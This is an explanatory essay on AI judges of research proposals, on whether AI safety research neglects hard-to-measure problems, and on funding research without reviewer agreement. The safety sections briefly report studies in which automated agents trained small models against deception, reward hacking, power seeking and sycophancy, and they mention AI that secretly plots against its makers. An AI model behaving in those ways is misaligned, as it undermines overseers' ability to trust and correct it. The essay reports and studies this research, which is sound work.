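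The same arithmetic can help a funder. If a judge picks the better of two projects 60% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority verdict from 25 repeat comparisons will be right 85% of the time. But if it always gets the same 40% of pairs wrong, repeating the comparison won't help.

Co-Scientist also writes new hypotheses based on the winning ones, which could strengthen a bias further. In a simple model, half the ideas in a pool are measurable. In each round, ideas are compared in random pairs, and the loser is replaced by another idea of the winner's kind. If the judge prefers the measurable idea in 60% of mixed pairs, measurable ideas will make up 89% of the pool after ten rounds. Co-Scientist selects less strongly than this, because it keeps its old hypotheses and sometimes writes new ones that are deliberately unlike them.

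Another agent summarises what the reviews and debates have in common and adds this summary to every agent's instructions. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a search for a drug to treat a disease of the nervous system. If 90% of reviews notice that a proposed drug can't pass from the blood into the brain, the summary makes sure all later reviews check for this. If most reviews shared a mistaken objection, it could spread in the same way.

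Some of what Co-Scientist rewards is set by its design. Its default criteria include plausibility, novelty and testability, and it revises hypotheses to make them more feasible and easier to test. The size of the eventual benefit isn't a default criterion, though a scientist can add it. The theory of ion transport might do well on testability if it predicted the conductivity of a simple crystal, but the default criteria wouldn't explicitly count the batteries it might improve in fifteen years. On the other hand, the reviewing agent doesn't reject a hypothesis because of a single error. It checks whether the faulty assumption is fundamental, and other agents can repair one that isn't. This reduces the advantage of a critic who needs to find only one missing step.

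Some of Co-Scientist's suggestions have done well in laboratory tests. Experts chose five existing drugs from its top suggestions for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and three of them acted against leukaemia cells. They then tested three drugs that nobody had tried against the disease, and one was far more potent against one type of leukaemia cell than against non-cancerous cells. These results don't show that the tournament picked well, because the tests covered only highly ranked ideas that experts had also approved. When experts ranked the output of four AI systems on 11 research goals, Co-Scientist came first overall, but its average rank was 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 expected by chance. Laboratory tests on cells also give results quickly, so even if every test had succeeded, we would learn little about how well the system handles slower research.

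### Ideas that sound impressive

*HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) compared an AI judge's ratings of research ideas with what researchers went on to publish. Two systems built on the same language model each wrote 100 AI research ideas. One could look up papers published before June 2023, and the other received only the name of a topic. Jiang compared every idea with 27,589 papers from the next 30 months. An idea that didn't closely resemble any of them scored zero. Any other idea took the score of its best match, weighted 60% on citations and 40% on whether a leading conference had published the paper.

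Ideas from the system that read papers matched at least one later paper 81% of the time, compared with 42% for the other system, and their average score was 2.5 times as high. But the judge, a different language model, gave the two sets almost the same overall rating, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. It rated the other system's ideas as more novel and likely to have more impact.

Among the better-informed ideas, too, those that the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.29), as did those it rated as likely to have more impact (−0.22). Only its feasibility ratings correlated positively with the scores (0.25). The judge gave 8 out of 10 to a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI systems, which matched no real paper. It gave 7.33 to a specific proposal for making image generators more efficient, which did match one. Jiang describes the overrated ideas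 as "grand but vague".

If other AI judges behave like this one, judging research by argument may reward empty ambition, which is nearly the opposite of what its critics fear. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Jiang used only one judge and a correlation of −0.29 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Among the 100 less informed ideas, the correlation was −0.14, which could easily be due to chance.

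The scoring also favours ideas that resemble what other people were about to publish. The median score for the better-informed ideas was 0.403, and a match at a leading conference is worth 0.4 on its own, so citations seem to have added almost nothing for a typical idea. The theory of ion transport would have scored zero if nobody had published something similar within 30 months. Even a judge who rated novelty perfectly might therefore get a negative correlation between novelty and score, because ideas far from current work are both more novel and less likely to be matched. Wang and colleagues also found that highly novel papers overtake others only from the fourth year after publication, which is after Jiang stopped counting. The method can't distinguish an idea ahead of its time from a vague one, and Jiang acknowledges that it may undervalue revolutionary ideas.

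The judge's preference for the less informed ideas is harder to explain away. The same model produced them without reading anything on the topic, so it would be surprising if they were more promising. Looking things up might help the judge too. When Gottweis and colleagues showed Co-Scientist's reviewing agent ideas that had already been published, it rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one.

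Models that rate novelty on a scale also tend to give scores near the middle. Schopf and Färber found this with RINoBench, a test that compares models' judgements of ideas with experts' judgements, and a successor to it in August 2026 showed the same tendency. If a funder adds up scores for different qualities, a truly new idea loses most of its advantage when the judge rates almost everything as moderately novel. This matters less in a tournament, because a narrow win counts as much as a wide one.

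Jiang's judge read each idea alone, with nobody arguing against it. An opponent could have pointed out that the game-theoretic framework was too broad to test, so a debate might correct this fault. It would help less with predicting what other scientists will find useful. *TastyBench* reports that leading models were "quite bad" at predicting how fast papers would gain citations, though it warns that citation speed is probably a flawed proxy for good research.

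### Lenient or strict on request

AI judges also approve plans that can't achieve their stated aims. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the hypotheses and planned experiments, without the results, from 1,099 papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference. The conference's reviewers had rated 641 of the papers high for soundness and 458 low. Twelve AI models then judged whether the planned experiments could properly test each hypothesis.

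On average, the models approved 91.8% of the strong proposals and 74.0% of the weak ones. A funder who relied on such a judge would approve about 927 proposals, of which 37% would be weak, compared with 42% of all the proposals. The reviewers had seen the results, which might have influenced their marks, so Ho and colleagues asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved 64.8% of those the researchers considered unsound.

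Ho and colleagues also told the models to assume that a proposal was weak unless it was clearly strong and well justified. The models then approved only 19.9% of the weak proposals, but also only 36.2% of the strong ones. GPT-5.4, which had been the most accurate model under the ordinary instructions, rejected every proposal.

The stricter instruction puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the proposal. When the burden falls there, a lack of evidence hurts a long-term project in a debate. The experimenters created this condition by changing the instructions, and a funder who finds its AI judge too kind will be tempted to do the same. Projects with distant benefits would probably suffer most, since nobody can clearly justify a claim about 2041. That is a guess, because Ho and colleagues asked only about the quality of the experiments, not about the value of the research.

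A lenient judge wouldn't help long-term projects much either. If it approves 84% of proposals, somebody else has to make most of the decision, and may choose by whatever is easiest to compare. The models did detect some faults. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 strong proposals so that the experiments plainly didn't fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It seems to detect obvious contradictions but miss subtler weaknesses, which an opponent might point out in a debate.

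### Choosing between two proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models prefer the same research proposals as AI safety researchers do, as a step towards automating some of that research. A model wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In the final test of 92 pairs of proposals, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most of the other models did no better than chance.

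With so few pairs, luck can move a model's score about ten percentage points up or down, so Fable 5 did only narrowly better than chance. Two later models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the errors were systematic. Fable 5 judged 69% of the 74 pairs correctly when the two proposals answered different questions, but did much worse on the other 18, where both answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, even though the instructions told them not to. When they hid the question, models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. Running more matches wouldn't correct this bias. The bias might make a judge unfair to conceptual research, which often begins by arguing that people have been asking the wrong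 question.

TASTE can't show whether AI judges are biased against long-term work. The human proposals that inspired the test were for four-month empirical projects by one or two people. A judge that always marked down fifteen-year theoretical projects could still get a perfect score, because the test contains none.

Baig and colleagues may also have removed the hardest decisions when they chose which pairs of proposals to use. They kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. This was sensible, since a test needs answers that other experts would mostly accept. Before any discussion or filtering, though, researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues they weren't paired with only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. From the recorded discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 23% of disagreements to different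 expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and 21% to different weights given to importance, novelty and the chance of success. A funder choosing between the conductivity project and the theory of ion transport faces both kinds of disagreement. Some of the rest came from mistakes, such as misreading the proposal (17%) or not knowing about earlier work (9%), which an AI judge might help a panel avoid.

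Models do much better when somebody else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight research problems in AI and measured how efficiently they designed experiments. The best model matched the best human expert's results with less than half as much computing. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

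*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a slightly different conclusion. It had AI systems read the literature up to 2025 and write proposals, then compared these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the fields' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches and expected success. As in Jiang's study, a system scores well by anticipating what people are about to do, so proposing a good idea that everyone else has overlooked lowers its score.

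A model that is good at designing experiments may still be bad at judging what to study. In TasteVal, the model gets the result of each experiment and can adjust the next one, which nobody can do when choosing between projects that take fifteen years. A funder impressed by the model's experiments might also trust it to choose projects, and end up funding excellent experiments on problems that weren't worth studying.

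### What debate adds

Judges in these tests usually hear no opposing side, so the tests don't establish how AI debates would treat a research proposal. But the experiment with short stories found that training models to win debates can make judges more accurate. An experiment from October 2026 found that debate corrected human judges more reliably than it corrected weaker AI judges. If that holds for research proposals, a funder would have a reason to keep a human judge even if AI systems did all the arguing.

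The difference may partly reflect how easily irrelevant details affect AI judges' decisions. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, some models changed the probability they gave to their preferred one by up to 25 percentage points. Longer arguments seem to reduce this problem. Gottweis and colleagues found that Co-Scientist's simulated debates ranked good hypotheses more accurately than simple comparisons did, and that the ranking depended less on which hypothesis came first.

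Nobody knows the right choice between two lines of research, so experimenters can usually check only whether the judge agrees with experts, as in Yusuf's comparison of AI models with British grant reviewers. By this test, a judge that picked up the experts' bias against long-term work would appear to be improving.

Discussing a proposal doesn't necessarily bring experts closer to agreement either. One reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers could revise their judgements after a discussion while the models couldn't. This may be unfair to the models, but discussion didn't increase researchers' agreement with colleagues outside their pair, which was 53% before and 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only among judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident, from 59% to 68%, and each figure rests on so few comparisons that the rise could be chance. Fogelholm and colleagues also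 found that discussion didn't make two grant panels agree more.

No published experiment seems to have varied how long a project takes to produce results, or how measurable its progress is, while keeping everything else about the project the same. So neither critics nor defenders of judging research by argument can cite a direct test of whether AI debates favour quick, measurable results.

Such a test wouldn't be hard to run. An experimenter could write a proposal, state its chance of success and the value of success, and make two versions that differ only in whether the benefit arrives after one year or fifteen. Each version would then compete in debates against the same rival proposals. It is reasonable to value the later benefit somewhat less. If the funder discounts the future by 3% a year, for example, a benefit delayed by fourteen years is worth about two thirds as much. The experimenter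 could therefore raise the payoff of the fifteen-year version by half, so that the two were worth about the same, and see whether it still lost more often. A second pair of versions could have the same horizon and differ only in whether the team reports its progress in numbers or in words.

If the odds and payoffs were stated, the experimenter would know which choices were mistakes without waiting for any project's outcome. Real proposals don't come with agreed odds, so a judge that passed this test might still be biased when it had to estimate them. The test also wouldn't show which options debaters neglect to propose, because the experimenter would choose the proposals.

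## Does AI safety research neglect problems that are hard to measure?

Some AI safety researchers believe that their field avoids problems that are hard to measure, and they give plausible reasons why it would. But figures on how the field divides its effort are hard to find, so the evidence is mainly what people who work in it say. AI agents that do measurable work cheaply could now make any imbalance worse or better.

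### Problems that leaders can't see

Wei Dai (2025) argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that solving some safety problems may do more harm than good. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and governments can readily see and understand it. A legible problem can still be hard to measure. For example, a minister can easily grasp the danger of an AI that secretly plots against its makers, though that danger is very hard to measure. A benchmark, or standard test, can also measure failures that no minister has heard of. "Visible" and "hidden" are less confusing names for Dai's two kinds of problem.

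Dai reasons that leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while they can see a serious unsolved problem with it. They may well release one with a hidden problem, because they don't know about it. Solving a visible problem therefore removes a reason to wait and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones.

Suppose companies will release a powerful AI system once researchers solve the visible problems, in 2030, but the hidden ones won't be solved until 2034. The release comes four years too early. If more people work on the visible problems and solve them by 2028, it comes six years too early. But if someone gets leaders to understand the hidden problems, they wait until 2034. Dai concludes that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it. Making it visible may also have to come first, since a company is unlikely to adopt the solution to a problem it doesn't recognise.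 Dai expects researchers and funders to overlook many of the same problems, which would explain why so few people work on them.

The argument depends on leaders actually delaying releases. One reader pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot had called itself MechaHitler. Dai replied that the argument still holds for whichever problems really would delay a release. That makes it much narrower, because Dai's examples of such problems include a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons or says it wants to wipe out humanity, and a lot of safety research deals with less blatant failures.

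Dai began thinking about this after feeling uneasy at the news that Carlsmith, a philosopher, was joining Anthropic. The model spec sets out how Anthropic's AI should behave, and another reader thought a poor one was extremely unlikely to make the company slow down. If so, Carlsmith could improve the spec without bringing any release forward. Research on a visible problem might even delay a release, because governments have a reason to be cautious if researchers keep failing to stop people from bypassing a model's safeguards.

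Other readers questioned the line between visible and hidden problems, because visibility depends on the audience. Some safety researchers find it obvious that people could gradually lose their influence as AI takes over their work, while others think this won't matter if AI does what its makers intend. Visibility also comes in degrees, and trying to solve a half-understood problem may be a good way to get leaders to understand it. Some problems will become obvious as AI systems improve, and a researcher who expects this can prepare an answer now without first persuading anyone.

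People may ignore some hidden problems because those problems don't matter. Dai at first gave no examples, expecting most readers to misunderstand or dismiss them, and published a list only after many people asked. That worry is fair, but withholding examples leaves a funder with no easy way to tell whether a hidden problem is real.

### Looking where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) compares most safety researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

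Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows when nobody can check its answers. She correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob works on AI debate and soon gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Bob's results are easy to see, but whether they make humanity any safer is very hard to measure.

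This process could quickly shift a field toward easy problems even if nobody preferred them. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and each year half of those on hard problems and a tenth of those on easy ones give up. After three years, about 12 people are left on hard problems and 73 on easy ones, so 85% of those who remain work on easy problems.

Wentworth thinks researchers also avoid the hard part of a problem when they can't see how to make progress on it. They turn to something easier and tell themselves that it will help or that future AI will do the rest. He mainly blames recruitment through university clubs, because he thinks seeing how to make progress on the hardest problems takes roughly the ability of a physicist with a doctorate. If he is right, more patient funders wouldn't help much unless they also found different people.

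But he assumes that the field neglects hard problems and doesn't try to show it, saying that answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages. His story about Alice and Bob can't show it either, as he partly concedes, because the easy problems might be the right ones to work on. The field would look the same if the hard problems were hopeless for now and Alice was wise to leave.

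One critic compared Wentworth to the language researchers who insisted that neural networks learned only the surface of language and missed its essence, although the networks later succeeded. Another critic doubted that researchers shy away from difficulties, since in their experience the field rewards people who point out new ones. An organiser of a conference that Wentworth had praised shared some of his concerns but thought it silly to dismiss most of the field's work. Informed people therefore disagree with Wentworth, but none of these replies includes a count of how many researchers work on each problem.

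### Dividing the work with machines

The balance between easily measured and hard-to-measure safety research may soon depend on which research AI systems can do. Carlsmith classifies research by how people can evaluate it, not by the kind of thinking it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research by this standard because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Much safety research is also empirical. Researchers can run experiments on AI models faster than biologists can on animals, and they can look inside the models. Conceptual safety research includes working out how AI might become dangerous, which strategy to follow, and whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe.

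Carlsmith would automate the empirical work first and use that automated work to find better ways of judging the conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people notice the mistakes. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce those results.

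This seems a sensible plan, though it works better for catching errors than omissions. If an AI points out a gap in an argument, a person can usually check that the gap is there, but there is no similar way to check an AI's report that nothing is missing.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more worried. They focus on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge. One such task is deciding which research directions deserve resources and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Training AI agents on human approval doesn't correct for these misjudgements, because it removes only the mistakes people notice.

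They also warn that agents built on the same model will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and they all miss the danger whenever that assumption is false, the chance is 10%. A company that treated these studies as independent would be far too confident.

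### Ten failures that come with a score

AI agents have already done well on safety problems that have benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures, including deception, leaking private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature and proposed ways to train a small open model. Each attempt took about half an hour of training, after which the agents saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

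Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The agents' score on a benchmark was the share of the gap they closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps would score 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. A method that left one benchmark no better than before would score zero.

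The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how success is measured). An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported 82% for deception and 41% for power seeking. The methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over to others.

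Twenty-eight safety researchers with relevant publications spent up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had one attempt and saw no scores, while the agents made about 150 attempts per failure. A researcher whose idea failed on one benchmark got zero, whereas an agent could see the problem and fix it. Smith and Winkler's work on the optimizer's curse also implies that the highest of 150 noisy scores will usually overstate how well the method works.

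Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%. These figures compare the average of the best agent methods from several runs with the average of all the human ideas. The best agent method did only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven, and see the results as a case for dividing the work. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would search for methods, and people would refine what the agents found.

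The agents can't do much about a failure that nobody has learned to test for. Chen and colleagues write that without benchmarks the agents "have nothing to hill-climb against". A failure may lack a benchmark because it is new or very rare, or because it seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth testing. Other failures may appear only when an AI works alone for days, which makes each attempt slow. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that safety could improve more slowly than AI's abilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

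### Will people move to the harder problems?

Cheap success on measurable failures could draw more effort towards them. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, running five agents for 48 hours costs $960, not counting the computing for training and tests, while having one researcher work on an idea for eight hours costs $1,200. A funder who wants visible improvement this year will find the agents attractive. If Dai is right, the improvement might also reassure leaders enough to release a system sooner, even though failures without benchmarks remain.

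The agents also try a narrow range of methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which is an established technique. Chen and colleagues got the agents to propose something more novel by having another model reject familiar proposals. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the resulting method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. So the agents can explore more widely when pushed, but only within a problem that somebody has already chosen.

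But automating well-specified problems could also free people to work on problems that agents can't yet handle. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that safety research has far more promising directions than people to pursue them, so work on a well-specified problem takes time from other work. Their agents studied how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. Anthropic reports that the agents recovered 97% of the performance that a model gains from training on correct answers, in 800 hours of combined work and at a cost of about $18,000.

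One of Chen and colleagues' results suggests that the measurable work wouldn't suffer much if they did. The team gave agents a researcher's idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets of runs performed about equally well. The agents in both sets read the same human literature, though, so this doesn't show that they could have managed without earlier human work.

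Whether researchers move to problems that are hard to measure probably depends on what their employers reward. Suppose 60 of a laboratory's 100 safety researchers work on measurable failures, and AI agents make each of them ten times as productive. Six of them could then produce the same results as before, and the laboratory could free the other 54. But a laboratory that judged its staff by results per year would have a reason to move the 40 who work on other problems onto measurable failures too. Even if the 54 were free to move, Wentworth would doubt that many of them could make progress on the hardest problems.

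Someone would still have to decide which problems deserve attention. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers on AI systems that improve themselves, found that the strongest gains came where a reliable check existed, such as a proof checker. It treats choosing what to evaluate as a separate problem that better checks don't solve. AI models are not yet good at making that choice, judging by their weak agreement with safety researchers in *TASTE*.

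### What anyone has counted

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the most complete recent survey of the field, organises about 800 links, but its reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. Its *Evals* page lists 34 papers on testing what models can do and 13 on testing how well they act on their own. Measurement is therefore a busy area, but these counts don't cover conceptual work elsewhere in the field.

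The review's *Orthodox Problems* page counts research agendas by the problem they address. It lists 24 on the difficulty of specifying human values and six on making AI systems accept correction or shutdown. Both problems are hard to measure, so researchers don't ignore all such problems. But the counts don't show how many people work on an agenda, or whether an agenda about human values consists of philosophy or training experiments.

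Someone could make a rough estimate from the review, because its entries include approximate numbers of full-time staff, but they would have to classify each agenda themselves. The review labels each agenda's general approach, but it labels *Pragmatic interpretability* "cognitive" even though that work relies heavily on experiments.

Without such an estimate, we have to rely on testimony, which conflicts. Dai and Wentworth think researchers crowd into work that is easy to see or easy to do. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wants proxy tasks for most projects, thinks its field already does too much research without clear milestones. Both may be right, since researchers can avoid the hardest problems and also fail to test their work on easier ones. Carlsmith has found that some people in the field think conceptual work is basically the only kind that matters and others think it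 is basically irrelevant, so even an accurate count of staff wouldn't settle how many people should do it.

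## The case for funding some research without agreement among reviewers

If researchers have to persuade a group to get money, and groups prefer safe work, a funder could spend part of its budget without requiring a group to agree. It could let one manager or reviewer choose some projects and pick others by lottery. It could also give trusted scientists several years of funding without making them defend each project in advance. The evidence for this last method is much stronger than for the others. Scientists with long, flexible funding have produced more highly cited work than similar scientists without it.

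### Why ordinary rewards discourage exploration

A funder that rewards success as it arrives can discourage exploration, even if it has no prejudice against it. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker over two periods, each ending in success or failure. The worker can use a conventional method with a known chance of success, or a new method whose chance of success is unknown. The new method looks worse at first, but one success with it would make it look better than the conventional one. The worker can also shirk, and the employer sees only the results.

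Suppose the conventional method works half the time, and a new method is equally likely to be useless or to work 80% of the time. The first attempt with the new method then has a 40% chance of success. Someone who uses the conventional method twice can expect one success. Someone who tries the new method first, then keeps it if it works and switches to the conventional method if it fails, can expect 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02 successes. Over ten attempts, the second person can expect about 6 successes and the first person 5.

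Now suppose a funder drops anyone who fails in the first period. The conventional method then gives 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 successes on average, and the new one gives 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.72. A researcher who wants as many successes as possible will stay with the conventional method.

Manso works out the cheapest contract that gets the worker to explore. It pays nothing for an early success, because the conventional method is more likely to produce one. It pays for success in the second period, so someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails.

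Sometimes the employer should pay for early failure, depending on whether early failure or two successes in a row is better evidence that the worker explored. In the example, early failure is 1.2 times as likely with the new method as with the conventional one (0.6/0.5), and two successes are 1.28 times as likely (0.32/0.25), so the employer should put any extra reward on two successes. If early failure were the stronger evidence, it could be cheaper to reward that, along with later success so that nobody fails on purpose.

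The employer has to promise all this in advance. Manso proves that a series of short contracts can't motivate exploration as cheaply, and in some cases can't motivate it at all. A funder that intends to be patient but makes a new decision every three years may therefore get little exploration. Manso's argument is still compatible with dropping some people, because the threat of losing the money discourages shirking as well as exploration, and either effect can be larger.

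The model also applies only if the late success comes while the employer can still reward it. A funder could promise the ion transport theorists a reward in 2041, but some of them will have retired by then.

### The lemonade stand

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested these ideas in laboratory experiments with 379 people. Participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location and the lemonade's price, colour, and sugar and lemon content. A letter from the previous manager described a recipe that sold well in the business district and said he had never tried another location. The school was the most profitable location, but the old recipe did badly there.

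Ederer and Manso paid different groups in different ways, and recorded how many people had found the best location by the end.

| How participants earned money | Share who found the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds only | 80% |
| Last 10 rounds only, but the game ended early if profits were low | 45% |
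| The same threat, with compensation if the game ended early | 65% |

People on a fixed wage were free to fail, but they explored less carefully. Only 55% of them kept a proper record of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those paid for the last 10 rounds. This suggests that security works better when it comes with a reward for later success. The threat of an early end removed most of the benefit, and compensation restored about half of what was lost.

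The experiment shows that the timing of rewards can change how much people explore. It can't show that exploration is usually worthwhile, because Ederer and Manso put the best location somewhere new. If the previous manager had already found it, the same contract would have paid people to waste ten rounds exploring.

### Howard Hughes investigators

The best evidence from real science concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American non-profit that supports scientists at their own universities. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, studied 73 life scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, mostly for five years. HHMI tells its investigators to take risks and lets them change direction whenever they like. It dropped about 15% of them at the first review, which is lenient, and how much they had published made no clear difference. At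 the second review it dropped 28% of those who remained, and publications did matter. Anyone HHMI dropped received two more years of funding.

Azoulay and colleagues had no information on the scientists who narrowly missed an HHMI appointment, so they compared the HHMI scientists with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who worked in the same fields but depended on grants from bodies such as the NIH. The HHMI scientists were more successful to begin with. They had already published an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1% by citations, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners.

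To make the comparison fairer, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their career stage, sex, type of laboratory, NIH funding and earlier successes. They dropped 49 people who had no good match in the other group and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI scientists. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

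By this method, an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, the number among the most-cited 5% by 55%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%. The two groups published at about the same rate for the first three years, and a gap appeared only after four or five. A funder comparing them after three years would have concluded that the extra freedom had no effect.

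HHMI scientists also published about 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign of greater risk-taking, since an institute that merely picked brilliant people shouldn't have produced more flops. But anyone who publishes more papers will publish more flops. In the two sets of estimates that can be compared directly, flops rose by 31% and 37% while total papers rose by 26% and 25%, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. The paper's evidence on topics is more convincing. HHMI scientists used newer keywords than the prize winners, and their later papers had less in common with their earlier ones.

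When HHMI scientists applied to the NIH, its panels scored their applications worse than the prize winners'. This might mean the panels disliked exploratory work, but scientists who already have plenty of funding may also write worse applications.

### A package nobody has taken apart

HHMI selected its investigators carefully, funded them for longer, let them change course, gave them detailed advice from leading scientists and provided generous budgets. Every investigator got all of this, so we can't tell from the comparison which part helped. A public funder that copied only the five-year term might get most of the benefit or none of it.

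Selection is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Azoulay and colleagues could adjust for what scientists had already published, but HHMI's judges may have recognised people who were about to try something new. Azoulay and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because similar judges had chosen the prize winners. The blog Nintil calls the reported effect huge, "perhaps too good to be true".

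Another problem is that HHMI investigators didn't publish more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues reply that this may be a poor measure if good ideas are scarce and extra money can't produce many more of them. But a funder with a fixed budget has to choose between a few generous appointments and many ordinary grants, and the study doesn't show that the generous appointments are the better use of the money. Azoulay and colleagues also doubt that HHMI could expand very far, because its detailed feedback takes up a lot of eminent scientists' time and less gifted researchers might not respond to freedom in the same way.

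An experiment could separate some of these effects. After one panel chose a group of scientists, the funder could randomly assign each of them a three-year or seven-year grant, and randomly require some of them to follow a plan. If everyone had the same annual budget, any difference in yearly output would come from the length of the grant or the freedom to change course.

The geneticist Mario Capecchi's experience suggests that this freedom matters. In 1980 he asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third project. He spent most of his effort on it anyway and had strong results within four years. When he applied for renewal, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel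 Prize for the work in 2007. This is only one case, and nobody has counted the scientists who ignored similar advice, found nothing and lost their grants.

### Managers with their own authority

Another way to avoid needing agreement is to let one person decide. DARPA, the American defence research agency, is the usual model. Its managers fund several competing approaches to the same technical goal and give more money to those that reach their milestones. The UK's ARIA and Germany's SPRIND were set up recently to take similar risks, and both are too new to judge on research with a fifteen-year horizon.

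Backing several approaches makes it easier to accept a high chance of failure. If five independent approaches each have a 20% chance of success, there is a 67% chance that at least one will work. But Franzoni and Veugelers point out that it is hard to know whether approaches are independent. They also think funding in stages suits only projects that can start small, which are the exception in the natural sciences because equipment is so expensive. The theory of ion transport, with its early crystal test, would be such an exception.

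There is some evidence that managers choose differently from panels. Wang describes a study by Goldstein and Kearney of ARPA-E, an American agency that applies the DARPA model to energy. Its programme directors favoured proposals that divided reviewers and proposals that reviewers called creative. The projects they chose did no worse in the short term, but we can't infer much from that about whether they will do better in the long term.

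However, people with the authority to fund research without reviewers' agreement can still be cautious. From 1990 to 2006 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) let its programme directors award small grants for exploratory research without any outside review. Franzoni and Veugelers cite an evaluation by Wagner and Alexander, who judged the programme highly successful in producing transformative science. Yet the directors routinely spent only a small part of what they were allowed to, even though they had no panel to persuade.

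This makes the programme's success harder to interpret. Directors who make only a few awards can save them for the most promising ideas, so the results might have been worse if they had spent the full allowance. It also suggests that a funder needs to do more than remove the panel. It might have to require directors to spend the money, or assure them that a failed project won't harm their careers.

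### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets a reviewer have one proposal funded whatever the rest of the panel thinks. In the earlier panel meeting example, either of the two reviewers who gave the bold proposal 9 out of 10 could have used a ticket to get it funded.

This seems to be common. Wang reports that in one Swiss funding call, 53 of the 239 rejected proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the level needed for funding. There would therefore be plenty of proposals to rescue with tickets, though this doesn't show that they deserved to be rescued.

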